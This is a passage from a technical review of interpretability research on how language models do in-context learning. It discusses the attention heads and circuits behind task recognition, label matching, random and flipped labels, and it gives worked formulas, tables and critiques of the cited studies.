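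The flat curve for random labels is weaker evidence than it seems that recognition doesn't improve with model size. A large model that learns from correct pairs will presumably also learn from wrong ones, which lowers its score. Recognition could therefore improve with size while random labels do more damage, leaving the curve flat. The comparison with abstract labels is also flawed, because it changes the wording of the prompt along with the labels. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a large model may match the abstract labels to a concept from pretraining, which would make what they call "learning" an advanced form of recognition.

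Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed task recognition and learning from the label pairing through pretraining. They found that the two abilities compete, and that stronger competition goes with worse few-shot performance. If separate parts of the network handled them, they might be expected to develop side by side. Scores for each ability cannot show whether the competition is between different heads or within the same ones.

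### Heads that raise the label words

Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, looked for the heads directly. They use "recognition" more narrowly than Pan and colleagues, to mean identifying the set of possible label words. They call picking the correct word from that set "learning", even when the words' ordinary meanings would be enough to pick it.

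Their method starts from the last step of a transformer. Every token in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector, and its logit is the dot product of that vector with the final residual stream. The unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative" span a plane within a space of thousands of dimensions. Let $a$ be a head's output at the last position, $P$ the projection onto that plane, and $u_c$ and $u_w$ the vectors of the correct and the wrong label. The two scores are

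$$s_{\text{recognition}} = \lVert P a \rVert, \qquad s_{\text{learning}} = \frac{a \cdot (u_c - u_w)}{\lVert P a \rVert}.$$

The recognition score is the length of what the head writes into the label plane. The vector $u_c - u_w$ lies in this plane, so anything the head writes outside it doesn't affect the learning score. The learning score is the cosine of the angle between the head's contribution within the plane and the direction from the wrong label to the correct one, times the length of $u_c - u_w$. With more than two labels, the numerator of the learning score is an average over the wrong labels.

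Three imaginary heads illustrate the difference. For simplicity, the two label vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, and "positive" is the correct label.

| Head | Adds to "positive" | Adds to "negative" | Recognition score | Learning score | Effect on margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.71 | 1.41 | +1 |
| C | 3 | −3 | 4.24 | 1.41 | +6 |

Head A raises both labels without favouring either, as a recognition head should. Head B favours the correct label only slightly, but still gets the highest possible learning score because the score ignores the size of the effect. Head C ties for first place on both scores, although it only chooses between the labels. A high recognition score therefore doesn't prove that a head raises the label words as a group.

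Yang and colleagues computed the scores in six models of 3 to 34 billion weights, using seven classification datasets and eight demonstrations. They selected the top 3 per cent of heads on each score. Their main results are for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The recognition heads attended more to the demonstrations' labels than other heads did, while the learning heads attended mostly to the query.

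Yang and colleagues propose a geometric picture in which recognition heads align the residual stream with the label plane and learning heads then rotate it within the plane towards the correct label. When they added the recognition heads' output to an earlier state of the residual stream, the state moved closer to the plane. Adding the learning heads' output turned it towards the correct label without bringing it closer to the plane. The selection of heads nearly guaranteed these results, because they had chosen recognition heads for writing into the plane and learning heads for pointing at the correct label. Although the picture puts alignment first, much of the rotation happens before it, because the recognition heads sit in significantly deeper layers than the learning heads.

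The ablations are better evidence because they measure the model's answers. Yang and colleagues let the model answer with any token and recorded how often it chose one of the labels in the prompt. Removing the recognition heads cut that share from almost 100 per cent to about 20 per cent, and accuracy collapsed too. Removing the learning heads lowered accuracy by around 30 per cent but the share of valid labels by only around 10 per cent. The model still usually gave one of the labels, but it chose the wrong one more often.

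They repeated the ablations on two kinds of altered prompt. In one, they scrambled the letters of every demonstration text, which leaves no sensible mapping to learn. Removing the learning heads then made almost no difference, while removing the recognition heads was as damaging as before. In the other, they replaced the label words with arbitrary tokens such as "0" and "1". Removing the recognition heads then had little effect, while removing the learning heads was as damaging as usual. This suggests that the learning heads do more than apply the ordinary meaning of "positive". The result for the recognition heads is harder to reconcile with the rest of the account. Heads that pick up whatever labels the prompt contains should matter for "0" and "1" too, and Yang and colleagues had called recognition heads a task-invariant foundation because many of the same ones appeared across different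 datasets.

To test whether the heads' outputs are enough to produce the behaviour, they also summed the recognition heads' outputs on few-shot prompts and added the result to the residual stream of prompts without demonstrations. This raised accuracy to the few-shot level, while the learning heads' outputs had a weaker effect. But when the task was to write a short positive or negative film review, the reviews written with the learning heads' outputs got the best grades for sentiment and coherence from a language model. An open-ended task has no short list of valid answers to recognise, so making a few label words more likely helps little.

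Induction heads resembled the recognition heads. The top 10 per cent of induction heads ranked on average around the top 20 per cent for recognition, but only around the top 50 per cent for learning, as randomly picked heads would. Removing them caused much the same failure as removing recognition heads. Yang and colleagues infer that induction heads help mainly by steering the answer towards the possible labels, and less by selecting the correct one.

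Recognition heads explain well why a model given random labels answers "positive" or "negative" when it could have written anything, but not why its accuracy is higher when the experimenter compares only those two words, because a head like A leaves the margin between them unchanged. The learning heads are better candidates for explaining the higher accuracy, since they read the query and could apply the ordinary meaning of the labels to it. Neither altered prompt tests this. Scrambling the texts breaks the pairing, but it also replaces the reviews with gibberish, whereas prompts with random labels keep them intact. A more direct test would be to remove the learning heads while the model runs on prompts with random labels. If accuracy between the two labels fell to chance, the same heads would be applying the ordinary meaning when the pairing is useless.

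### Function-vector heads and induction heads

Making label words more likely does not help with a task like giving antonyms, where every demonstration has a different answer. Function vectors were proposed for such cases. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the heads that produce them with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

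To find function-vector heads, they shuffled the answers among ten demonstrations, replaced one head's output with its average over correctly paired prompts for the same task, and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct answer. They identified induction heads using repeated random tokens, as Olsson and colleagues had. In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2 per cent on both measures, and in the rest the overlap was between 5 and 15 per cent. The measures were still correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction measure, and induction heads ranked similarly on the function-vector measure.

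This correlation can make ablation results misleading. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they removed random heads. But when they kept the induction heads that were also among the top function-vector heads, accuracy in models with more than a billion weights fell only about as much as with random removal. Removing function-vector heads still greatly reduced accuracy when they kept the top induction heads. The gap between the two kinds of head grew with model size, and in the 70-million-weight model they mattered about equally. The choice of tasks probably contributes to the result, because a head that copies earlier answers helps little when the right answer hasn't appeared earlier in the prompt. But the shared heads could also explain why Yang and colleagues lost so much accuracy by removing induction heads, and researchers still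 disagree about what those heads do.

In training checkpoints of seven of the models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps, when few-shot accuracy also began to rise, and function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads began as strong induction heads and later lost that behaviour, but no function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction helps models develop a more effective mechanism, and they propose testing this by removing induction heads during training.

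Function vectors seem well suited to explaining task recognition, since they encode a task and need no demonstrations once extracted, but the heads that Yin and Steinhardt score highly may well encode the task without doing so independently of the labels. The score depends on replacing a head's output on a shuffled prompt with its average output from correct prompts. If a head encoded the task equally well from shuffled and correct pairs, this replacement would change little, and the head's score would be close to zero. The heads with high scores are therefore those whose output is worse when the pairing is wrong.

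### Correct answers that the prompt does not contain

Suppose all four demonstrations in the film prompt are positive reviews and the query is negative. A model that answers by copying labels can't write "negative", because that word isn't in the prompt. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this case in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning* to argue that copying is not the whole explanation. The models they tested sometimes gave the missing label anyway, even though the models could answer with any token and their accuracy without demonstrations was close to zero.

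They propose that demonstrations remove information. Without demonstrations, the residual stream at the end of "Donald Trump, label:" encodes many things about the name, and the model may continue with "President" when the intended task was to give the person's gender. Demonstrations would suppress the information irrelevant to the task so that the answer stands out.

To show that removing information can be enough, Cho and colleagues inserted a trainable filter into the model's residual stream and gave the model prompts without demonstrations. The filter compresses the residual vector (2,048 numbers long in their smallest model) to a few numbers, then expands it again. They trained only the filter, using correct answers. Compressing the vector to just two numbers considerably improved accuracy on SST-2. However, the filter must also add information, because after they retrained only the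 expanding half, the same model answered "A" and "B" instead of "positive" and "negative" with 84 per cent accuracy.

They then looked for heads that act similarly in ordinary few-shot prompts. They removed heads one at a time and measured how much of the variation in the residual stream lay in the directions the trained filter keeps. They call the heads whose removal lowered this share most "denoising heads", and these were seldom also induction heads. The one they examined most closely attended almost entirely to the query, much as Yang and colleagues' learning heads do. The two studies share authors, so this is hardly an independent confirmation. The table gives accuracy in per cent with eight demonstrations, averaged over six datasets except for the largest model, which they tested only on SST-2.

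| Model | Correct label in prompt | Correct label absent | Absent, denoising heads removed | Absent, random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 73.4 | 14.5 | 1.1 | 10.7 |
| Llama 3, 8B | 80.5 | 21.7 | 7.5 | 18.9 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 76.4 | 23.5 | 11.6 | 26.8 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B Instruct | 78.9 | 48.7 | 37.5 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3, 13B Instruct | 77.3 | 29.6 | 10.4 | 32.1 |

The second column of figures supports their objection, since a model that only copied labels would score zero there. Accuracy still fell by 30 to 59 points when the label was missing, which shows how much the models normally depend on seeing it. Removing the denoising heads reduced every model's accuracy more than removing random heads did, but accuracy dropped almost to zero only in the smallest model. Cho and colleagues searched only some of the layers in the larger models and may have missed heads there.

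Cho and colleagues also measured prompts with random labels, on a film-review dataset. The residual streams for different queries varied less along a single main direction than they did with correct labels, which they interpret as weaker removal. Some removal still took place, as one would expect from a partial loss of accuracy. This is a correlation, though, and their ablations used correctly labelled demonstrations. The account is also limited, since they found that no filter helped with naming a country's capital, where every input has its own answer, although one did help with naming a person's profession. A written instruction such as "Please predict the sentiment of this text" raised accuracy with almost none of the removal that demonstrations produced, so a model can also identify the right task in another way.

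### A circuit that attends only to labels

The most direct proposal for random labels comes from a network small enough to follow through training. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (*Beyond Induction Heads*, 2025) trained a transformer with two attention layers on artificial data. The inputs are noisy vectors from 64 classes, and each of three tasks assigns 32 labels to these classes in a different way. A prompt contains four demonstrations from one task and a query from a class that is not among them. The network can't solve the query by copying a label from the demonstrations, so it has to work out which task is in use and recall the label from its weights.

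Accuracy rose in three jumps. At first the network ignored the demonstrations, and its accuracy levelled off at 30 to 40 per cent, about what it would get by guessing among three tasks. In the middle phase, the first layer attended to the labels of the demonstrations and the second to the query, and accuracy reached about 75 per cent. In the last phase, the first layer combined each input with its label, the second attended to these combinations, and accuracy reached 100 per cent. As a check, Minegishi and colleagues trained networks restricted to the attention patterns of a single phase, and each levelled off at that phase's accuracy.

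They also tested the network on prompts with the four labels shuffled. Accuracy on these prompts rose as the middle circuit formed, as expected if the circuit registers which labels are present but not which inputs they belong to. They suggest that similar circuits in language models explain why random labels reduce performance so little.

What the circuit does with the labels makes the comparison doubtful. Minegishi and colleagues analysed it in a simpler version with two tasks, in which every class has its own label and no class appears twice in a prompt. For any query the network remembers two candidate labels, one per task. The correct one can't be among the demonstrations, so if a candidate does appear there, the other must be right. With $K$ classes, their formula for the probability that this happens simplifies to

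$$p = 1 - \binom{K-2}{4} \Big/ \binom{K-1}{4} = \frac{4}{K-1},$$

and the expected accuracy is $p + \tfrac12(1-p) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{2}{K-1}$. That is 79 per cent for 8 classes, 63 per cent for 16 and 56 per cent for 32, and the trained networks matched the predictions closely. The circuit works by ruling out labels it has already seen. In the film prompt, both labels have already appeared and one of them is correct, so the same strategy would be useless. A language model might have a circuit that attends only to labels, but it would have to use them for something else, such as identifying the task.

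The evidence from the small network also rests mostly on timing. Accuracy on shuffled prompts rose when the circuit formed, but the check with restricted attention patterns measured accuracy on correctly labelled prompts. The network also skipped the middle phase when there were 128 or more classes, or when the inputs were noisier.

Minegishi and colleagues examined a real language model, GPT-2 XL, on SST-2 prompts with two correctly labelled demonstrations. In early layers the label tokens attended to their own reviews, and in later layers the last position attended to the labels. This pattern matches the final circuit, which uses the pairing. They did not remove heads or randomise labels in GPT-2 XL, so the idea that a label-only circuit makes language models robust to random labels is still a hypothesis.

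## Linking inputs to labels that carry no meaning

A model given "Foo" and "Bar" as labels can't rely on what the words mean. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how well models of different sizes perform with such labels. They used seven datasets, including film reviews, question types, paraphrase and hate speech, and each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class. They scored every model on 100 queries per dataset, once with ordinary label words and once with "Foo" and "Bar" instead.

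On average, larger models did better with both kinds of label, and replacing the ordinary words with meaningless labels lowered small models' scores much more than large models'. On some tasks, scores rose sharply from one model size to the next. On RTE, with eight demonstrations per class, Google's PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights were close to chance, while the one with 540 billion did much better. On the ETHOS hate speech dataset, the jump came between 8 and 62 billion. OpenAI's two smaller Codex models were near chance on both datasets, and the largest scored above 80 per cent.

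Size can't be the only cause. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, lost more accuracy than the smaller GPT-3 models on many tasks when the labels became meaningless. Wei and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like one, which makes their conclusion about size partly circular. The sizes of the Codex models were also not public, so the cleanest comparison is between the three PaLM models, which differ only in size.

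Small models could also do the easier tasks. On SST-2, the smallest InstructGPT model scored 80 per cent with "Foo" and "Bar" as labels, and the next three scored 91, 94 and 93. But when the demonstrations came from SST-2 and the queries from Rotten Tomatoes, another collection of film reviews, the two smallest models dropped to 54 and 63 per cent, while the scores of the two larger models hardly changed. The two smallest models may have linked the labels to something narrower than sentiment.

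Almost any label works. The largest Codex model did about as well on most tasks with numbers, letters or names of fruit as labels as it did with ordinary words. But when Wei and colleagues replaced every input word with another word from the same prompt, even the largest models did no better than guessing on almost all the datasets. So a model that learns what a meaningless label like "foo" stands for still relies on what it learned about sentences in pretraining.

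### Where a sentence and its label can meet

A model has to work out the link and use it in a single pass through its layers. Here is the film prompt with unrelated labels:

```
The acting was wonderful -> foo
I left before the end -> bar
A warm and funny film -> foo
The plot made no sense -> bar
I would happily watch it again ->
```

Since attention reaches only backwards, what the model computes at the words "The acting was wonderful" cannot depend on "foo", which comes later. The label token is the first position where the model can combine information about the sentence and its label. At the last arrow, the model has to work out what kind of sentence the query is, find the labels that followed sentences of that kind, and make those labels more likely.

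Cho, Kato and colleagues (2024) proposed a three-step circuit in *Revisiting In-Context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models*. The model first gathers a representation of each sentence at the token just before its label, which is the arrow in the film prompt. Attention heads then copy this representation into the label token. Finally, heads at the last arrow find the label tokens whose copied representation resembles the query's, and copy their labels. In Llama 3 and Falcon models with 7 to 70 billion weights, classifiers and similarity measures detected the sentence's content where the circuit would put it. The heads that copy this content into the label token attended in almost the same way whether the label was right or wrong, so they should also work when the label is meaningless.

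Cho, Kato and colleagues tested whether the model uses these routes by blocking attention between the relevant positions in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The model's accuracy was 68.6 per cent with four demonstrations and ordinary label words, and 17.9 points lower without demonstrations.

| Attention blocked in every layer | Change in accuracy (points) | Change when blocking as many random connections |
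|---|---|---|
| From demonstration sentences to their arrows | −30.60 | −1.61 |
| From the query sentence to the last arrow | −28.38 | −0.55 |
| From demonstration arrows to their labels | −3.42 | −0.18 |
| From labels to the last arrow | −10.22 | −0.06 |

Blocking attention from the labels to the last arrow removed 10.2 of the 17.9 points gained from demonstrations, so Cho, Kato and colleagues concluded that other routes run alongside the circuit. The last arrow's representation of the query can go straight to the output, which gives an answer based on what the label words ordinarily mean. The model also predicts a label at each earlier arrow, and the last arrow can copy those predictions. Blocking attention between arrows removed 1.6 points. Several copies of the three-step circuit may also run in parallel in different layers.

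Blocking the link between sentence and label lowered performance by only 3.4 points in this test, which used ordinary label words. The model can do much of the task without the link when the labels are ordinary words, so the small drop is little evidence about how much the link matters for "foo" and "bar". Information could also pass directly from a sentence to its label token, without going through the arrow.

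In *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning*, Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) tested their hypothesis that a model first works out an answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, then turns it into one of those words. Suppose one prompt has the labels "true" and "false", and a second prompt for the same task has "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The queries differ, and the model answers "true" to the first prompt and "dog" to the second. The experimenter then copies the residual stream at the last position, in one layer, from the first run into the second. If the copied state holds an answer independent of the label words, the second run should now give "cat", which neither run gave before.

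In Gemma-7B, copying at the first 17 layers seldom changed the answer. Copying at layers 18 to 20 made the model give the predicted word at least 70 per cent of the time for nearly every pair of labels, including "foo" and "bar". Copying at later layers increasingly made the second run give "true", the first run's word. The same pattern appeared in three other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and in tasks about sentiment and news topics.

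The copied vector might have contained only the query sentence, leaving the second run to solve the task from scratch. Tao and colleagues checked this by having the first prompt demonstrate a task that the second prompt did not mention, such as telling government documents from fiction. The answer to that task still carried over more often than chance in nearly every setting, though less consistently. Because the method moves the whole residual stream, it doesn't identify the heads involved or explain how the model finds the right word for its answer.

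### One prompt through Gao and Gao's circuit

Gao and Gao traced the link between sentences and labels one attention head at a time. Their recent preprint covers only tasks with two classes, short sentences, one-token labels and at most 12 demonstrations. They worked mainly on the 36-layer base version of Qwen3-4B and found broadly the same parts in two models with 3 billion weights each. Some of their prompts sort ordinary sentences by topic or sentiment, and others sort strings of invented words by their endings, such as "kludom trolom blidom" and "tratak grodak gridak". The experiments below use different sets of prompts, so their effect sizes are not directly comparable.

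According to Gao and Gao, the residual stream at each label token in the film prompt comes to hold both the label's identity and the class of the sentence before it. At the first "foo", for example, it also encodes that the preceding sentence was positive. If a later head's key vectors encode the class and its value vectors encode the label's identity, the head can attend to labels that followed a positive sentence and retrieve "foo".

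To test the value part, Gao and Gao swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout each prompt without changing the sentences, which lowered the margin of the original answer by 7.18 nats. They then reran the original prompt with only the value vectors at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 taken from the swapped version. This reproduced 86 per cent of the swap's effect, while patching random sets of heads moved the margin by at most 0.03 nats. Patching the values in the eight heads that best distinguished the classes lowered the margin by 2.16 nats, but patching the keys raised it by 0.56, the opposite of the swap's effect.

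To test the keys, Gao and Gao kept the labels and replaced one demonstration's sentence with one from the other class, so that "foo" might now follow a complaint. This lowered the margin by 2.87 nats in prompts with six demonstrations. Patching the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 2.35 nats of this drop. The main text attributes that figure to the keys alone, but an appendix lists it for keys and values together. The eight sharpest heads give cleaner evidence, with −0.55 for their keys and +0.10 for their values. When the replacement sentence had the same class and length as the original, the margin moved by only 0.08 nats, so the effect depends on the sentence's class and hardly at all on its exact content.

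About twenty heads in layers 10 to 23 write the class into the label token. They attend from the label directly to the words of the sentence it labels, which may be why blocking attention from the arrow did so little damage in the earlier study. In patching experiments, the top twenty heads together account for 64 to 92 per cent of the effect, and no single head accounts for more than 5 per cent. The ablation evidence is weaker, because removing six of these heads did no more harm than removing six random ones.

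At the last arrow, the model also needs the class of the query. Gao and Gao replaced the query with one of the other class and patched the outputs of two heads, in layers 22 and 23. These heads carried 0.53 of the 1.33 nats by which the margin changed (40 per cent), while random pairs of heads carried less than 0.05. The two heads are at a similar relative depth to the layers of Gemma-7B where Tao and colleagues found an answer that did not depend on the label words.

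The direction that stands for the class at the last arrow is almost at right angles to the one at the label tokens, with a cosine of 0.07. A head can match them anyway, because it multiplies each by a matrix of its own before comparing them. Leaving out normalisation and an adjustment for position, the score for label token $j$ is

$$\ell_j = \frac{(W_Q h)\cdot(W_K r_j)}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $h$ is the residual stream at the last arrow and $r_j$ the one at the label token. The matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$ can turn two dissimilar directions into similar vectors. As a check, Gao and Gao measured how much of the two heads' output lay in the directions that later heads use for matching. The share was 64 per cent, against 4 per cent for a random space of the same dimension.

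About ninety heads in the upper layers, called reader heads, do the matching and copying. For the positive query in the film prompt, they attend more to the "foo" tokens than to the "bar" tokens. Gao and Gao chose twenty reader heads using one batch of prompts and removed them on another, which lowered the margin by 0.74 nats. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers raised it by 0.02. In a further test, they changed the class of one demonstration's sentence, and the outputs of the twenty reader heads accounted for nearly 60 per cent of the effect on the answer. Another group, the brake heads, pushes the output away from the most recent label and so affects how the order of demonstrations changes the answer.

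Qwen3-4B has so many readers partly because each one is weak. No head directly adds more than 0.2 nats to the margin, so a margin of 1.3 nats needs at least seven. Amplifying a few readers did not fully make up for removing the rest. On prompts with rare words as labels, removing 17 of the 20 lowered the margin by 0.89 nats. Quadrupling the output of the remaining three still left it 0.46 nats below normal, and an eightfold increase made the result worse. Gao and Gao infer that the removed heads carry information that the remaining three lack, but they leave open why training spread the task across so many heads.

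### How much attention the matching labels get

A reader's attention to the matching labels depends on how many there are and what else competes for attention. Give each position a weight, which is $e$ raised to its score, and let a label that doesn't match the query's class have the weight 1. Of the $N$ label tokens, $n$ match, and each of these has the weight $w$. The first token of the prompt, where readers put much of the attention they don't spend on labels, has the weight $s$, and all remaining positions together have the weight $r$. In these terms, Gao and Gao's formula for the share of attention on the matching labels is

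$$m = \frac{nw}{nw + (N-n) + r + s}.$$

Suppose that a matching label has the weight $w = 5$, the first token $s = 6$, and the remaining positions $r = 2$. The film prompt has two matching labels and two others, so $m = 10/(10+2+2+6) = 0.5$. The two "bar" tokens together get 0.1, and the head copies five times as much "foo" as "bar". With the same weights, the formula gives these predictions for other numbers of demonstrations:

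| Demonstrations | Matching labels | Calculation | Attention on matching labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 5 / (5 + 1 + 2 + 6) | 0.36 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 / (10 + 2 + 2 + 6) | 0.50 |
| 12 | 6 | 30 / (30 + 6 + 2 + 6) | 0.68 |
| 18 | 9 | 45 / (45 + 9 + 2 + 6) | 0.73 |

Any softmax head of this kind fits the formula if the experimenter measures its scores separately for each prompt. Gao and Gao tested whether the scores stay the same from prompt to prompt. They fitted the scores on prompts with 12 demonstrations, divided among two to six classes. In Qwen3-4B, the formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads. This count overstates the fit, because the 140 include heads that give the labels as little as 0.03 of their attention, and a prediction of zero would also be within 0.1 for those heads.

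The formula was fairly accurate on prompts with one demonstration per class, which Gao and Gao had not used for fitting. Its predictions were within 0.1 of the measured value for 69 per cent of heads in Qwen3-4B and 83 per cent in Llama-3.2-3B. With 18 demonstrations, the median errors were 0.15 and 0.13, which missed their target of below 0.07. Attention to the matching labels was lower than predicted in over 90 per cent of heads.

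In the worked example, the first token's share of attention falls from 0.14 with 12 demonstrations to 0.10 with 18, because more labels compete with it. In the real models it hardly changed. The sharpest readers in Qwen3-4B kept 0.34 to 0.36 of their attention on the first token at both lengths. One reader's total attention to the matching labels was 0.18 with six of them and 0.19 with nine. Extra demonstrations therefore share an almost fixed amount of attention, so the scores must change with prompt length. Gao and Gao can't yet explain why.

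They describe the process as retrieval and found no step that resembles gradient descent. The contrast is smaller than it sounds. For linear regression, one gradient step from $w = 0$ gives $w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a query $x$ is

$$w \cdot x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

This too is a sum of the labels, each weighted by how similar its input is to the query. The readers compute a comparable sum with softmax weights. A learner that takes many steps would differ because each later step corrects the remaining errors, which the circuit does not do.

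The weighted sum can also be used to predict the effect of random labels. In the random-label version of the film prompt, one positive sentence is labelled "positive" and the other "negative", and the negative sentences are split the same way. With the weights above, each label totals 5 + 1 = 6, so the readers would not raise either label above the other, and the prediction would have to depend on the ordinary meaning of the words. With a different random draw, the readers would give one label a higher total, perhaps the wrong one. If the same readers work this way with ordinary label words, they would fit the third internal story described earlier, in which the effects of random labels cancel out.

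### A signal that some label has repeated

With one demonstration per class, Qwen3-4B gave the right label about 20 per cent of the time. This rose to 60 to 80 per cent with two per class and 96 per cent with six. (Scores can fall below 50 per cent because the model may answer with any token.) The model used a label that appeared only once without difficulty if the other labels in the prompt repeated, so Gao and Gao looked for a signal about the prompt as a whole.

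Researchers compared pairs of four-demonstration prompts that differed only in their last two labels. For the film prompt, one version would have the labels "foo", "bar", "foo" and "bar", and the other "foo", "bar", "vex" and "baz". A single direction in the residual stream at the last arrow perfectly separated the two versions on pairs not used to find it. Prompts with repeated labels scored about +18 along this direction, and the others scored about −21.

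This comparison changes both repetition and whether the prompt has one right answer, because the positive sentences in the second version have two different labels, "foo" and "vex". The direction could partly reflect that ambiguity. There is also evidence that repetition itself matters. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 attend from a label token to earlier copies of the same token. Removing them lowered the signal on repeated-label prompts from +18.3 to −0.3, about halfway to the unrepeated value, while removing sixteen random heads barely changed it. Gao and Gao don't know what accounts for the other half. In a later run on new prompts, removing the same heads lowered the signal only from +18 to +13, so the size of their contribution is uncertain.

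The signal works mainly by reducing the readers' attention to the first token. When no label repeats, one reader puts 0.91 of its attention on that token. Gao and Gao added the signal to such prompts at the strength the model itself uses. In three readers, this lowered the first token's score by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching labels, whereas a random direction of the same length moved it by at most 0.2. The signal widened the gap between matching and non-matching labels by less than half a nat.

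In the worked example, switching the signal off might raise the first token's score by 3 nats, which multiplies its weight by about 20, from 6 to 120. The share of attention on "foo" then falls from 0.50 to 10/134, or 0.07. The head still attends five times as much to "foo" as to "bar", but it copies too little of either to affect the answer much.

The evidence about the answer is weaker than the evidence about attention. On prompts without repeated labels, adding the signal raised the margin by only 0.25 nats, with a confidence interval that includes zero, and adding twice as much raised it by 0.78. In another experiment, Gao and Gao removed the sixteen heads before adding the signal, which then raised the margin by 0.58 nats. When they removed the signal from the query vectors of twenty readers but left it everywhere else, the margin still rose by 0.43. Removing a random direction instead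 made no difference. The proposed route therefore accounted for only about a quarter of the effect, or a third with twice the signal, and they could not trace the rest.

### Classes that a model cannot link to a label

The circuit can match a query with the demonstrations only if the model recognises the relevant class in each sentence. Gao and Gao found several rules that their models never learned, however many demonstrations the prompt contained. These included word parity (presumably whether a word has an odd or even number of letters), the third letter of a word, and rules about digits. For these rules, no layer had a direction that separated the two classes at the arrow. For topic and sentiment, which the models did link to labels, there was such a direction by layer 13.

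That is only a correlation, so Gao and Gao also supplied the missing information by hand. On parity prompts, they wrote a class direction into the labels that matched the query and into the last arrow, and accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Accuracy barely changed when they wrote it in only one of the two places or used random directions instead. The later stages can evidently use a class once it is present. But they had marked the matching labels themselves, so the result doesn't show how a model might come to recognise a new class.

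An experiment by Wei and colleagues suggests that some models can do more than match labels to classes they already know. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers, and its label depended on whether a weighted sum of them exceeded a threshold. The weights and threshold were new each time and were never shown to the model. With 16 demonstrations per class, the largest Codex model scored 19 points above chance, and the smaller ones scored at most 9 points above it. An ordinary statistical classifier did better than all of them. The PaLM models could handle lists of up to at least eight numbers, and their size made little difference.

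A model can't have learned those classes in pretraining. It might copy the labels of lists of numbers similar to the query, but then it would be matching the inputs themselves rather than a class it had already inferred. Gao and Gao tested no task of this kind and no model above 8 billion weights, so their limit may not hold for in-context learning in general.

### Building the circuit

A circuit inferred from experiments on a trained model may have unnoticed gaps. Gao and Gao therefore built a circuit by hand, setting every weight of a transformer with three attention layers and no MLPs. In the first layer, some heads copy each sentence's class into its label token and the query's class into the last arrow, and another head marks repeated labels. The second layer averages these marks into a repeat signal, and the third contains the reader heads.

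This model behaved much as the account predicts. With repeated labels, its margin was 0.83 nats, and the first token got 0.02 of the reader heads' attention. Removing the head that marks repeats raised this share to 0.54 and lowered the margin to 0.39, and adding the signal back restored the margin. Without the heads that write the class into the label tokens, the margin was zero. The model shows that these parts are enough in principle, but it skips the difficult step of recognising the class from the words, because its hand-built residual stream already has a place for the class. It also can't show that training would produce the same design.

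Gao and Gao trained small four-layer transformers with 3.4 million weights on an artificial version of the task. Each "sentence" was three tokens that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes, and the labels changed with every prompt. In three training runs the labels repeated in every prompt, and in three others they repeated in half of the prompts. All six networks learned the task. Swapping the residual stream at a label token shifted the answer by 7 to 11 nats, and one or two heads in the last layer read from that position.

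None of the six networks developed a repeat signal. The best candidate direction classified new prompts correctly 45 to 62 per cent of the time, which is about chance, and the networks were equally confident with and without repeated labels. Copying the matching label was always right in their training data, so copying less confidently would not have improved their predictions.

Gao and Gao then changed the training task so that copying failed whenever no label repeated. In half of the new prompts, every label appeared once and the right answer was a random label absent from the demonstrations. Four of five networks learned the task, and all four developed a repeat signal. Their margins were about 9 nats with repeated labels and about 2 without. In one network, pushing the residual stream along the signal's direction cut the margin on prompts with repeated labels from 9.0 to 1.1 nats, and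 pushing it the other way raised the margin on prompts without them from 2.3 to 8.0. Random pushes of the same size gave margins of 5.8 and 1.8 nats, respectively. Two of the other networks responded strongly in only one direction, and the last responded weakly in both.

This training was almost certain to produce some signal that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, because the network had to treat them differently. The more informative result is that the networks learned to link classes to labels, and to read them back, without such a signal. Gao and Gao suggest that language models have the signal because, in ordinary text, labels that never repeat are poor evidence of a consistent rule. A direct test would require training language models on texts that vary in how reliable unrepeated labels are, then comparing the strength of the signal.

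## When flipped labels contradict the meaning of the words

Unlike "foo" and "bar", the labels "positive" and "negative" have ordinary meanings that can conflict with the demonstrations. In the flipped version of the film prompt, the demonstrations support "negative" as the answer to "I would happily watch it again", while the ordinary meaning of the words supports "positive". To follow flipped labels, a model has to extract the pairing of inputs and labels from the prompt, as it does with "foo" and "bar", and this pairing has to outweigh what the model learned in pretraining.

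Wei and colleagues tested flipped labels in the same 2023 study in which they used "Foo" and "Bar". On the six datasets with two classes, they again used 16 demonstrations per class and flipped a growing share of the labels, from none to all. They always scored answers by the original labels, so a model that scores 80 per cent with correct labels would score 20 per cent with all labels flipped if it followed the demonstrations completely. Flipping half the labels makes them random, so that condition is a version of Min and colleagues' experiment.

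Wei and colleagues tested models from the GPT-3 (about 350 million to 175 billion weights), InstructGPT, Codex and PaLM (8 to 540 billion weights) families, as well as Flan-PaLM, which is PaLM further trained on tasks phrased as instructions. The sizes of the InstructGPT and Codex models were not public, so the researchers assumed an order by size within each of these two families.

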